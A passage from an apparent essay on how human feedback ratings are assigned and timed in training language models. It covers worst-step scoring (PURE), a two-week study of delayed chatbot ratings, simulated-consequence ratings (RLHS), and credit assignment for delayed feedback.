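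Dividing a total also assumes that good passages make up for bad ones. Suppose one answer's four sentences score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, with the 0.1 given for a false claim, while another answer's four sentences all score 0.6. The first answer has the higher total, 2.8 compared with 2.4, but an evaluator who can't accept a false claim would choose the second. Zhang describes PURE, a 2025 method for mathematical reasoning that judges a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum, so that good steps can't make up for an error. That may be closer to how people react to a serious fault, but it would poorly describe someone who forgives a small slip in an otherwise excellent answer.

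### Ratings before the consequences

If the evaluator doesn't notice the false claim, they may approve the answer, and spreading the rating equally over its tokens then rewards the claim along with everything else. The evaluator may find out that the claim was false only after acting on the advice.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers rely too much on ratings that people give immediately after a conversation. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again when it detects a related event. Someone who asked for travel advice, for example, might get the second request after receiving a booking confirmation by email.

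Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Ratings of trust and relevance changed the most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options, not just because time had passed.

This is weak evidence for a general decline in trust. The change was barely significant (p = 0.045), and participants rated six qualities. If none had really changed and the six were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold would still be about one in four. Being asked to reconsider may also prompt people to look for faults. But the argument only requires that people sometimes learn something relevant after giving a rating, which they obviously do.

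*RLHS* (2025) tries to provide that information earlier by showing evaluators a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the advice before asking for their rating. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way were more useful than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied with them. However, the simulation has to predict the consequences correctly, which the researchers expect to be harder when a decision involves many stages.

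Later ratings also make credit assignment harder. A traveler who gives a low rating after a bad trip may be reacting to the chatbot's choice of hotel, to their own late booking or to the weather. Knox and colleagues' distinction between decisions and outcomes also applies, since good advice can turn out badly by chance. If travelers were also shown the original answer in the follow-up and asked which statement had turned out to be wrong, this one could point to the false claim that the hotel had free parking, and the training method would not have to find it among 300 tokens.
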